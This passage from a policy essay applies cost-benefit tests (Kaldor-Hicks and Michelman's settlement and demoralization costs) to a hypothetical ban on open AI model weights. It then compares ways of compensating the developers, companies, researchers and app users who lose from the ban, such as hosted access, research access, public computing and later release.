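The usual economic test is the Kaldor-Hicks test, named after the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, who proposed versions of it in 1939. A policy passes if the winners could compensate the losers, even if they don't.

The winners include sellers of closed models as well as the people the ban makes safer. The 500 companies that switch pay about $98 million more for access. If the sellers keep 40% of this as profit, they gain about $39 million, which reduces the net cost of the ban from $453 million to $414 million. The ban passes if the extra safety is worth more than $414 million. At the low end of Greenblatt's estimate for models that help amateurs make biological weapons, the safety would be worth more than 200 times that amount. If the danger were a thousandth of his estimate, or $100 million to $1 billion a year, the ban might pass or fail.

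The result can also depend on whether users' losses are measured by willingness to pay or willingness to accept. Suppose the users' $58 million is what they would pay to keep the model, and they would demand seven times as much to give it up. Their loss becomes $406 million under willingness to accept, and the ban's net cost rises to $762 million. A ban that provides $600 million of safety would then be worth its cost under willingness to pay but not under willingness to accept.

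The test's defenders say a government that follows it in thousands of decisions will make nearly everyone richer over time, because people who lose from one policy will gain from others. This argument is reasonable for an app user who loses $5, but a laboratory that loses several years of work may never get a comparable gain. The test also doesn't settle whether anyone should receive compensation.

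### When paying costs more than it is worth

The American law professor Frank Michelman addressed that question in a 1967 article, *Property, Utility, and Fairness*, by comparing settlement costs with demoralization costs. **Settlement costs** are the time, effort and money needed to handle claims. **Demoralization costs** are the harm caused specifically by leaving people unpaid, including the resentment of the losers and their sympathisers, and the work and investment that people later hold back because they fear similar treatment.

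The payments only move money from taxpayers to claimants, so they count as neither settlement costs nor demoralization costs. Under Michelman's rule, the government should pay compensation when settlement costs are lower than demoralization costs. It should drop the policy if the net gain is smaller than the lower of the two.

The next table applies the rule to the imaginary ban. Nobody has measured demoralization over a restricted AI model, so those figures are guesses.

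| Group | Claims | Settlement cost per claim | Total settlement cost | Total demoralization cost | Pay? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | 1 | $500,000 | $0.5 million | $5 million | Yes |
| Companies | 4,500 | $8,000 | $36 million | $90 million | Yes |
| Research groups | 300 | $5,000 | $1.5 million | $6 million | Yes |
| Home users | 50,000 | $60 | $3 million | $1 million | No |
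| App users | 10 million | $20 | $200 million | $10 million | No |

The government would spend $200 million to give app users $50 million. If only one user in ten applied, it would still spend $20 million to hand out $5 million. Cash for app users passes the test only if handling a claim costs less than $1, the amount of demoralization assumed for each person. New Zealand's price list for banned guns kept costs down because owners could prove their claims by handing in their guns. Someone who would have used an unpublished model has no such proof, so the government would have to investigate each claim at great expense or pay anyone who asked.

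Taking the lower of the two costs for each group gives a total of $49 million. Under Michelman's rule, the ban therefore needs to provide at least $463 million of safety, not $414 million.

The answer for companies is less certain than the table suggests. The $90 million assumes that each unpaid company later holds back investment worth $20,000 to the economy. If the true figure were $5,000, demoralization would cost $22.5 million, less than the $36 million for handling claims, and the companies would get nothing. Michelman's test also favours people who expect to be paid. If a government never compensates anyone, its citizens may stop resenting it, and under the test their low expectations would then be a reason to keep refusing.

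Michelman also proposed a fairness test that avoids some of this difficulty. Under this test, refusing to pay is fair if the claimant could see the refusal as part of a general practice that exposes people like him to less risk in the long run than paying such claims would. An app user could accept a refusal, because he would otherwise pay taxes to process millions of tiny claims. The small laboratory has more reason to object, since it is unlikely to save enough in taxes to make up for its loss.

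### Payment in kind

The best alternative to cash is probably structured access, a term that comes from a 2022 paper by the AI governance researcher Toby Shevlane.

**Subsidised access** could cover the extra $98 million the 500 companies would pay for closed models, but a government might get the same result without a subsidy by licensing several secure hosts to run the barred model and compete on price. Open models are cheap largely because many companies compete to run them. Nagle and Yue found 16 providers offering DeepSeek-V3, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered GPT-5. If the price fell to the open level, no company would need to lose more than the $24,000 it attaches to privacy and independence, and the companies' total loss would fall from $350 million to $108 million. But each extra host is another place from which someone could steal the weights, so the government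 would have to limit the number of hosts and inspect them.

Hosted access is less useful to companies that want to change the model. Airbnb told congressional investigators that closed models offered it "limited flexibility". A host could let customers retrain the model on its servers while blocking dangerous changes, but customers could not download the retrained model.

**Research access** has to allow more than ordinary hosted use does. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a Northeastern University project that received $9 million from the US National Science Foundation, runs large open models on shared computers and lets researchers send code that reads or alters the models' internal calculations. The same method could work for a model with secret weights, with checks to stop anyone from copying them.

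If such a service cost $12 million a year, it would be cheaper than paying research groups $30 million in cash, and the public would still get their discoveries. But the developer should not decide who gets access, because it might turn away researchers who could embarrass it. Researchers would also need a promise that they may publish critical findings.

**Public computing** means free or cheap time on powerful computers, which researchers and small companies could use to run and adapt permitted models. In 2023 an American government task force proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years on such a national research resource. Computing time would help a university that can't afford its own machines, but it would not close the four-month gap in ability. A laboratory that wanted the barred weights might value $100,000 of computing at only $60,000, so it would do better with $70,000 in cash.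 But computing time attracts fewer false claims than cash, because it is worth little to people who have no use for it.

App users need compensation they don't have to apply for. The government could fund a good open model below the danger threshold, which any company could build into its apps. If a share of $30 million in public money made the apps worth $5 a year more to each of the 10 million users, it would make up their whole loss and avoid the $200 million in settlement costs. This would be less precise than cash, because it would also help people who had lost nothing, but it would be far cheaper to deliver.

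**Later release** costs the government little money once the danger has passed, but its value depends on who wants the weights. A company that gets them a year late will probably have found a better model by then. A researcher who studies how models work can still learn a great deal from an old one, and so can a historian or a court that needs to know how it behaved. A government that promises later release should therefore require the developer to preserve the weights until then, because the developer might otherwise delete an outdated model.
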